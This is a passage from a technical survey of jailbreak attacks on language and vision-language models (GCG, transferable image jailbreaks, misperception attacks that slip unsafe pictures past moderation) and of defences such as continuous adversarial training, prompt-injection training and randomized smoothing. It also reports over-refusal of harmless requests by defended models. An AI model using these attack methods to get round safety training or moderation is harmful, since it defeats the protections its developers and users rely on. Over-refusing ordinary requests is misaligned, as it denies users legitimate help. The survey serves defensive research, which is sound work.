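To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built harmless puzzles with known solutions. For example, a language model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the earlier text opened one just before the name. They used brute force to find such rare continuations in GPT-2, then ran each attack to search for any text that triggered them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates were still only 30.6% and 9.5%. The failure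 of these attacks was therefore not evidence that a model was safe.

The image attacks succeeded in every case on three vision-language systems, one of which was tested in two versions. They started from images of random noise and needed average L2 changes of between 0.86 and 3.91, depending on the system. One system, Mini GPT-4, passes its image embeddings to a copy of Vicuna whose weights its developers had left unchanged. So inputs that defeated Vicuna's safety training evidently existed, but it was still unclear whether text could have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser might succeed.

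Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published GCG the following month. In the exact-string test on Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded 88% of the time, while GBDA and PEZ never did. Because all three attacked the same model, the difference had to come from the optimisers, which strongly supports the conjecture for Vicuna. The test was somewhat easier than the earlier one, since the attacker wrote the entire user message and there was no prior conversation. GCG also didn't make text attacks as powerful as image attacks, since it produced the exact string on Llama-2-7B in only 57% of cases.

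### Whether image attacks transfer

An attacker without access to a model's weights can optimise an attack on open models and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues did this with text, optimising one block of tokens on two families of open chatbots. The block made GPT-3.5 comply with 47.4% of 388 harmful requests and GPT-4 with 29.1%, but Claude 2 with only 1.8%. They suspected the attack worked well on the GPT models partly because Vicuna, one of the open chatbots, was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

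Adversarial images turned out to be much harder to transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) studied more than 40 open models. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

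Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image made to attack one model transferred only to very similar models. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The attacked model scored about 87.5%, and three models that started from identical weights but trained on additional data rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes, raising its score from 30% to about 40%. Transfer also failed when the second model had identical starting weights but its developers had first trained the projector by itself. An image made to attack eight models very similar to a target did transfer strongly to it in most cases, but an outsider rarely has access to eight models that similar to a commercial one.

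Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allow about 10¹⁰⁴ combinations. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million, so the optimiser can easily find one that exploits the quirks of eight models at once. They stressed that they had not shown transferable attacks to be impossible, and that a different optimisation process might find them.

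Gupta and colleagues instead attribute the transfer failure to the projector. In their view, each projector translates pictures into its own internal coordinates, so a picture acts on the language model like an injected vector. They tested this on vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Text attacks optimised on two models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of the other 14, but never on others. Attacks that bypassed the projector by changing its output directly also transferred. This is good evidence that the projector matters. But all the models take pixels as input, and pixel attacks transfer well between image classifiers, so the distinction between inputs and internal representations doesn't by itself explain the failure.

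Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, confirmed that image jailbreaks transfer poorly and found that tiny random changes to the attacked model's weights could stop an image from working. As the optimisation continued, the attack also relied more on fine, high-frequency patterns that carry little meaning. Correcting both tendencies raised the success rate on LLaVA-v1.6, a model the attack was not optimised against, from 35.2% to 43.8% on AdvBench and from 70.0% to 72.7% on another test set. The uncorrected attack's rates are high compared with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, but each attack seems to have had many attempts, since the average number of queries per request on this model was about 35 to 68.

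Other researchers report broader transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised one picture against several models and found that it also worked on unseen architectures. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) needed to optimise against only one model. They restricted the optimiser to patterns that survive random changes in position, size and angle, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies with the intended meaning instead of one exact wording. Their picture transferred substantially better than pictures from earlier gradient-based methods.

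This success fits the idea that too much freedom had prevented transfer, and it revises Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result much as they had anticipated. It is weaker evidence about the strongest commercial systems, because the three proprietary models tested (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small or older.

Attacks that make a model misidentify what is in an image, without trying to override its refusals, transfer far better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures so that models would describe a different picture. They optimised the changes using only open image encoders from the CLIP family, yet the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same encoders.

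An attack that makes a model misperceive a picture can exploit similarities between models. Models that describe pictures correctly must represent similar content, and Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of different image encoders represent it in similar ways. A jailbreak picture must also pass through a particular language model's own projector and then overcome that model's safety training. Misperception can still cause harm without a jailbreak. Nie and colleagues used their method to get unsafe pictures past content moderation, and giving the models more time to reason did not reliably stop the attack and sometimes strengthened it.

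## Training language models on perturbed embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack on embeddings takes about ten gradient steps, few enough to repeat throughout a model's training. Developers can therefore train a language model to behave well under the worst perturbation of its input embeddings that a short attack can find. This method, called continuous adversarial training, adapts a standard defence for image classifiers to text.

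### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

T(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input x, and E is the average over the training data. The inner problem is to find the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights θ that lower the loss under that change. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch, treats the result as the maximum, and updates the weights once. The next batch needs a new attack because the old one may not work on the new weights.

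A linear model shows how adversarial training affects the weights. Suppose the model gives the correct label whenever the score w · x is positive. An attacker who can move x by an L2 distance of up to ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₂. For x = (1, 0.1), the weights (1, 0) and (0, 10) both give a score of 1. But with ε = 0.2, the worst-case scores are 0.8 and −1, so adversarial training favours the first.

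Researchers first applied this method to word embeddings to improve accuracy. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did so for text classifiers in 2016. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues introduced FreeLB, which trained models such as BERT to give stable outputs under small changes to their embeddings. No text corresponds to a perturbed embedding, but that didn't matter for improving accuracy. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues asked whether such training could also protect chatbots from jailbreaks made of real text.

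An alternative is to search for real tokens during training. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with R2D2, which runs five steps of GCG for each attack. Each step checks 512 candidate texts, so attacking one prompt takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. Ten gradient steps on embeddings take 10 forward and 10 backward passes. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, a full R2D2 run needs 299 times as many passes as the more compute-intensive of their two methods.

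The difference in GPU-hours is smaller, about tenfold. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two for continuous training of a model of the same size.

### One update, step by step

The first of Xhonneux and colleagues' methods, CAT, uses two kinds of data. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the harmful reply ŷ that the attack aims for. The rest are ordinary conversations, which teach the model to remain helpful. An update has four steps:

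1. Draw a batch of 64 examples, with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.
2. Look up the embeddings of each harmful request and add an adjustable vector δᵢ to each one.
3. Ten times, take a signed gradient step that makes ŷ more probable, and shorten any δᵢ whose L2 length exceeds ε.
4. Keep the perturbations fixed, compute the loss below, and update the weights.

L = −½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

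During an attack, the first term makes the refusal more probable and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. The third rewards good answers y_u to ordinary prompts x_u. R2D2 already used a loss with these three parts, so CAT differs mainly in how it finds the attack.

The second term can decrease without limit because a log-probability has no lower bound. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore reduce the effect of each of the first two terms to almost nothing once that term falls below a threshold.

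The limit ε is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. The main text gives values from 0.05 to 0.1, although the paper's list of settings goes up to 0.3. CAT only moves the embeddings of the request, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' attack adds extra vectors.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are written p₀:

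h = [log p(y | x + δ) − log p(ŷ | x + δ)] − [log p₀(y | x) − log p₀(ŷ | x)]

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. At that point, the trained model's ratio of refusal probability to harmful-reply probability is e², or about 7.4, times the frozen copy's ratio without an attack. The loss rises equally on either side of h = 2, so making the model ever more inclined to refuse does not keep lowering it. The frozen copy always receives the unperturbed request because perturbing its input made training unstable.

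### Results against real text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the attack success rate. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

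| Model | Training | GCG success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
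| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and settings indicate CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR result as 40%.)

The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with ten attack steps and 62.5 with a single large step. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give across only four models. When they removed the limit on the perturbation,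 the embedding attack broke every trained model.

R2D2 scores low on harmless requests because of a flaw in its training data, where most harmful requests are blunt commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. Earlier tests missed this because they used the usual chat formatting for the harmful requests but not for the questions that measured usefulness.

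Later tests also found more over-refusal after CAT. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, Dékány and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% before CAT and 50.8% after it. Answer quality also fell. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), a judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. CAT lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.1% to 77.1%.

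The robustness results also vary between runs and between models. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model, and it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. CAPO had a perfect score on Phi-3-mini, but when Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained Mistral-7B with it in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. On Llama-2-7B, CAPO blocked every attack they tried.

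### Perturbing inner layers

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the input embeddings to the vectors that the model computes in an inner layer. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write it for classifiers as

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + λ max_{H̃ ∈ B(H, ε)} L(f(x; H̃), y) ]

H contains the vectors at the chosen layer, B(H, ε) is the set of allowed changes to them, and f(x; H̃) is the output when the altered vectors H̃ replace H. Casper and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with attacks that raised the loss. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues used attacks aimed at particular harmful replies, as CAT does.

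The inner loop still takes most of the computation, about two thirds with eight steps in He and colleagues' setting. They computed the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, with 25% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed, and trained only a small correction to the inner vectors. This saved 29.6% of the computation per training step but moderately reduced robustness. Correcting only the last token failed because attention brings in information from the other attacked positions, so the correction had to cover several tokens at the end of the text.

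Evidence is mixed on whether perturbing inner layers works better than perturbing embeddings. Dékány and colleagues measured the share of requests on which at least one of seven attack types succeeded. For Llama-3-8B, this share was 82.5% after CAT and 40% for a publicly released model with latent training. When they repeated the latent training with the official code, the share was 67.5%. On Zephyr-7B, one version of latent training lowered the share to 52.5% but also cut accuracy on an easy science test from 81.0% to 31.7%.

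### Starting from paraphrases

CAT leaves models much more exposed to rewritten requests than to GCG. MixAT therefore moves the centre of the perturbation. In half of its training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, drawn from 40 rhetorical strategies, and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings:

T_MixAT(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

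In the other half, MixAT perturbs the plain request, as CAT does. Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with training on paraphrases alone and with DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests.

| Training of Zephyr-7B | Paraphrase attack success (%) | GCG success (%) | At least one attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5 | 85 | 100 |
| CAT (retrained) | 25 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
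| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 55 | 77.5 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 12.5 | 15 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on paraphrases protects against paraphrase attacks, and training on embedding perturbations provides most of the protection against GCG. Most of the benefit comes from using both, but perturbing the paraphrases also seems to help. MixAT, which does this, had a lower combined attack success rate than DualAT, which uses paraphrases and perturbations separately, at eight of the nine mixing ratios.

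The combined rate was also low on larger models, at 15% for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. GCG remained the strongest attack on several models. Using GCG examples in a tenth of the training lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, but made training about eight times longer. The models still refused too many harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-32B answered only 47.2% of those in XSTest.

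Zhang and colleagues left the attacks unchanged and gave more weight to the examples on which the model did worst. Instead of averaging the losses L₁, …, L_n, they used

τ log( (1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ) )

together with a term that helps set τ. For four losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary average is 1 and each example has a weight of 25%. At τ = 1 the formula gives 2.67, and the hard example has 95% of the weight. On Mistral-7B, this lowered CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in usefulness. On Zephyr-7B it lowered the average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

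### Why should this work on real text?

The success of CAT against GCG is surprising, for reasons that are easiest to see as a series of premises:

1. CAT's attacked inputs lie within ε of the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Hardly any of these inputs correspond to text. Two embeddings of average length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 lengths apart, which is 4.5 to 9 times the limits in the main text.
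3. GCG adds whole tokens and PAIR rewrites the request, so their prompts lie outside the region that CAT trains on.
4. Good behaviour inside a region does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.
5. GCG's success nevertheless fell sharply after CAT, and training without perturbations had almost no effect.

The premises are compatible, because the fourth only rules out a guarantee. In the linear model, replacing token u with token v changes the score by at most ‖w‖ · ‖e_v − e_u‖. Training that reduces ‖w‖ to resist small perturbations therefore also reduces the effect of large ones, including swaps between real tokens. A deep network can behave differently far from its training data, so this benefit may fade with distance. That would be consistent with PAIR still succeeding against Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini after CAT, since a rewritten request can be very far from the original.

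### A proof for a simplified transformer

Fu and Wang prove a result of this kind for a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_q. In each prompt, a hidden vector w sets each answer to yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and the model has to work out w · x_q from the examples. The model has one layer of attention without the usual softmax, and an embedding matrix W turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ.

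During training, the attacker can move each example's embedding Wxᵢ by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can move each of the last M inputs xᵢ by up to ρ before the model embeds it. This reproduces the mismatch in CAT, which trains on changes to embeddings but has to withstand changes to the input.

The exact training problem is hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on its loss. In the solution, ε² appears in the same place as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's coefficients. In one dimension, with many examples and inputs of variance 1, the solution multiplies the usual prediction by

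s² / (s² + ε²)

where s is the single entry of W. For s = 1, the factor is 1 without perturbations, 0.8 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1. Training on perturbed embeddings thus makes the model respond less to its examples, which also reduces the effect of any change an attacker makes to them.

For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the average error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

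The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O(·) omits constant factors. For a given W, the first term falls as ε grows, so larger perturbations in training give a better bound against attacks on the input.

The second term doesn't shrink, and it accounts for the model's loss of usefulness. With a very large ε, the model predicts a value close to 0 for every query. An attacker can hardly influence such a model, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

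The bound also favours embedding matrices whose singular values are similar. If ε = 0.5 and both singular values are 1, the fraction in the first term is about 1.9. If they are 2 and 0.5, it is about 128. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT on the spread of the singular values:

β Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is their average. They tested this version, ER-CAT, on six chatbots. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered GCG's success from 23.6% to 15.6% at a small cost in answer quality. On Vicuna-7B, the share of comparisons won rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of comparisons won fell from 45.7% to 29.7% without a consistent gain in robustness.

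These results support the theory only weakly, because ER-CAT also used a safety-loss weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5. The lower weight alone could improve answers and make attacks easier, and both changes occurred on Vicuna-7B. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 also had no consistent effect.

The theory also covers only a linear model that outputs one number, while real chatbots have many non-linear layers and produce text. Its attacker makes bounded changes to real-valued inputs instead of choosing tokens. This second difference is easier to address than the move from linear to deep models, because swapping one token's one-hot vector for another's is a change of L2 length √2, and a bound on all changes of that length would include every such swap.

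According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Fu, Ding and Wang found in 2025 that training a model on added text of one length protects it against quadratically longer attacks. Doubling the length used in training would then roughly quadruple the length of the attacks covered. This result also draws on a theory of simplified transformers, but it matters for token searches too, because short attacks are easier to search for during training.

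### A less encouraging result for prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried continuous training against prompt injection on Llama-3.1-8B and abandoned it. They placed ten adjustable vectors in or after the hidden instruction and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps to make the model more likely to obey it. They then trained the model to prefer an answer to the user's own instruction. The baseline used the same training loss with ordinary text injections.

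| Attack during training | Success of fixed attacks (%) | MMLU-Pro score (%) | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Ordinary text | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Vectors at random points, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Vectors at random points, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
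| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. All six continuous versions removed most of the original vulnerability, but none did as well as ordinary text. Doubling the number of steps improved security but damaged the model's abilities.

The comparison covers only six fixed attack templates, and the baseline's success against them is misleading. Under three adaptive attacks, the same model failed 84.6% to 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues then tried adversarial training with text, in which another language model had up to 240 attempts to improve each injection. With the training loss unchanged, the attack success rate rose slightly under the fixed templates, from 1.8% to 2.3%, but fell to between 23.5% and 31.9% under the adaptive attacks. A model can therefore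 score slightly worse on the fixed templates and still be much more robust. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the continuous versions, so their robustness remains unknown.

CAT moves the embeddings of the harmful request itself, whereas Chen and colleagues added vectors that started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They mention no limit on these vectors, but ten steps at their learning rate would move each one by at most about 0.3. That is roughly a quarter of the length of a typical token embedding in R1-Llama, which has the same architecture, so the vectors probably stayed fairly close to where they started.

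The training loss may also have mattered. It compared the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the attacked input, where the original is insecure, whereas CAPO uses the original's behaviour on the clean input. Chen and colleagues also switched to the clean input in their final method, SecPO, and this change reduced the success of adaptive attacks by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. None of the six continuous versions included it.

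Finally, training a model to refuse more readily can help against harmful requests, but not against hidden instructions. A harmful request usually remains recognisable after an attack, so the model can defend against it by refusing a wider range of similar inputs. A hidden instruction may be harmless, such as a request for an anagram, and the model should ignore it only because it appears in the data, while still completing the user's task.

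## Gaussian smoothing for images and for embeddings

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing provides a certificate, and it works with networks of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to certify an image classifier with a bound from research on privacy, which understated how robust the classifier was. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then derived the exact bound for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

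### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g runs f on noisy copies of the input x and returns the most frequent label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. p_A is the probability that f classifies a noisy copy of the input as A, the winning label.

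An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. When σ is large relative to δ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f receives almost the same inputs and its average answer can't change much. The certificate uses this overlap to calculate a distance within which no δ can change the smoothed prediction.

### The worst classifier that fits the evidence

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and the defender knows only that f outputs A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A. For g to still output A after the attack, f must also output A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Many classifiers have the same p_A at x, so Cohen and colleagues look for the one that does worst after the attack.

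A classifier amounts to a choice of the set S of points that it labels A. The worst one has a set with probability p_A in the original cloud and as little probability as possible in the shifted cloud. What matters for each point z is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable z is under the attacked input divided by how probable it is under the original. For Gaussian noise the ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

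The worst classifier fills S with the points that have the lowest ratios until S has probability p_A under the original cloud. No classifier is worse, because exchanging any part of S for an equally probable part outside it would leave that probability unchanged but add points with higher ratios than those removed, which would raise the probability of A under attack. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide between two statistical hypotheses.

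The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The points with the lowest ratios therefore fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

S = { z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖ Φ⁻¹(p_A) }

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the direction of δ, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it, which leaves

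P(A under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This exceeds ½ as long as the expression in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16. A change of length 0.8 leaves A with at least 77% of the votes. With a change of length 1.2, A's share could be as low as 47%, so the certificate no longer applies.

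With more than two labels, the radius is R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the half-space classifier has the same probabilities and fails just beyond R. A real network may well withstand larger changes, but showing this requires more information about the network.

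The proof holds whatever the network's weights, design or training, and even if f gives random answers. The noise added to the attacked input must have the same distribution as the noise added to the original, so σ must not depend on the input. The proof covers only attacks whose size is measured by L2 distance.

### Estimating the vote

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often f returned it. From this count they computed a lower confidence bound on p_A and put it into the formula. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the bound is ½ or less, the method gives no certificate.

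The number of copies strongly affects the radius. If the classifier labels 99% of the copies A and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.99 with 1,000 and 1.14 with 100,000. Even if it labels all n copies A, the lower bound on the probability of A is only 0.001^(1/n), so 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers on 49% of the images, using a smoothed classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. For a radius of 2, they certified 19%, using one with 57% ordinary accuracy. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

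The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, so it is usually trained on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes a later alternative, denoised smoothing, which avoids training a classifier from scratch. Predicting takes far less computation than certifying, and 100 noisy copies per image gave 65% accuracy in 0.15 seconds. But an attack just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and with so few copies the classifier may then abstain.

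*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls randomized smoothing the most scalable form of certification, but says the tens to hundreds of thousands of runs it needs per input are impractical for large models that read both images and text.

### The same proof for a sentence

A defender can apply the proof to text by adding the noise after the embedding lookup. A sentence of n tokens with d-dimensional embeddings is then a single vector of n × d numbers, and f is the rest of the model. The derivation does not depend on whether the numbers came from pixels or an embedding table, so the certificate remains valid. It covers every list of vectors within L2 distance R of the sentence's embeddings, but no text can produce most of those lists.

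The practical question is which real sentences lie in this ball. If an attacker replaces k tokens and the embeddings at those positions move by distances d₁, …, d_k, the whole sentence moves by

√(d₁² + … + d_k²)

If each replacement moves its embedding by 0.8, two replacements move the sentence by 1.13 and three by 1.39, so a radius of 1.16 covers any two such replacements. If the nearest other token is 1.3 away, the same radius covers no replacements, and the certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same answer to the same text.

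| Share of votes for A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 | Replacements covered if each moves 0.8 | Replacements covered if each moves 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 2 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 | 3 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 1.86 | 5 | 2 |

(The table uses exact probabilities. Estimates from samples would give slightly smaller radii.)

The number of replacements covered grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the radius covers four times as many. But with 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote can't give a radius above 1.91, which is enough for five replacements of 0.8 each. Covering more requires more noise, which makes the sentence harder to classify.

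Images tolerate a lot of noise partly because neighbouring pixels show the same object. Cohen and colleagues point out that the same noise destroys less of a high-resolution picture, so a classifier for such pictures can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. Text has less of this redundancy, because the words around a noisy embedding may suggest the original word but don't repeat it. Losing that word can matter, since a single word such as "not" can decide the answer.

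A defender who knows which replacements an attacker may use, such as a fixed list of synonyms, can turn the ball into a certificate against word replacements. For each position, the defender finds the allowed replacement whose embedding is furthest from the original word's. The certificate covers any k replacements if the squares of the k largest distances add up to less than R². This works because each token's embedding comes from a fixed table, so changing one word doesn't move the vectors of the others.

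### Whether synonyms are close and opposites far

An embedding certificate is most useful if harmless changes lie inside the ball and changes of meaning lie outside. In the toy example from the start, "good" and "bad" were 0.22 apart, so a certified radius of 1.16 would mean that the smoothed classifier gives them the same label.

In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) based their method on the premise that synonyms are close together. They measured the distances in GloVe between words in film reviews and each word's first four synonyms, and found them mostly concentrated around similar averages. This is weak support for the premise, because they drew the synonyms from each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, which guarantees that the distances are fairly small. They also did not compare these distances with the distances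 to opposites. Mrkšić and colleagues' lists of GloVe neighbours suggest that opposites would often be as close as synonyms.

Words can also be too far apart for the certificate to cover a change from one to another. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. They estimate that a radius of 0.2 in GloVe covers about 7% of changes drawn from a word's three nearest neighbours. In the embeddings they used for BERT, a radius of 2 covers 53% of changes drawn from the nearest five and 11% of those from the nearest fifty. Most of the nearby vocabulary is therefore outside these radii, and the figures don't distinguish synonyms from opposites.

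A defender can't solve this by shrinking the embedding table. If the defender multiplies every embedding by 0.1 and the next layer's weights by 10, the model computes the same function, but a replacement that used to move the embedding by 0.8 now moves it by 0.08. A radius of 1.16 would now cover 211 replacements, but if σ stays at 0.5, the noise is ten times larger relative to the embeddings, so p_A and the radius would both fall. If the defender also reduces σ to 0.05, p_A stays the same, the radius becomes 0.116, and the certificate covers two replacements again. A radius in embedding space therefore means little without knowing the distances between tokens.

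Training the embeddings can change which words are close. Zhang, Yao and colleagues minimise a word's average distance to its k synonyms minus its average distance to m randomly chosen other words. This brings the synonyms into a smaller ball. But a random word is seldom an opposite, so this loss does little to separate opposites such as "good" and "bad".

Some defences add the noise after a trained encoder, which may combine information from several words. The Gaussian proof then covers a ball in the encoder's output space. To turn this into a certificate for text, the defender must also prove how far each allowed change can move the output, and replacing one word may move every vector. CISS, a 2022 method, combines such an encoder with smoothing. According to Zhang, Hong and colleagues, it provides a radius only in the encoder's space, not as a number of words.

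Other certificates don't rely on distances between embeddings. *CluCERT* (2025) masks and replaces words instead of moving vectors. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies inputs that combine tokens with continuous data and gives each part its own limit.

### Insertions and word order

Insertions are a particular problem for a certificate based on L2 distance, because they shift every later word by one position. If the embeddings of successive words are about 1.3 apart, one insertion at the front of a hundred-word review moves the list of embeddings by about 13, far more than any radius above.

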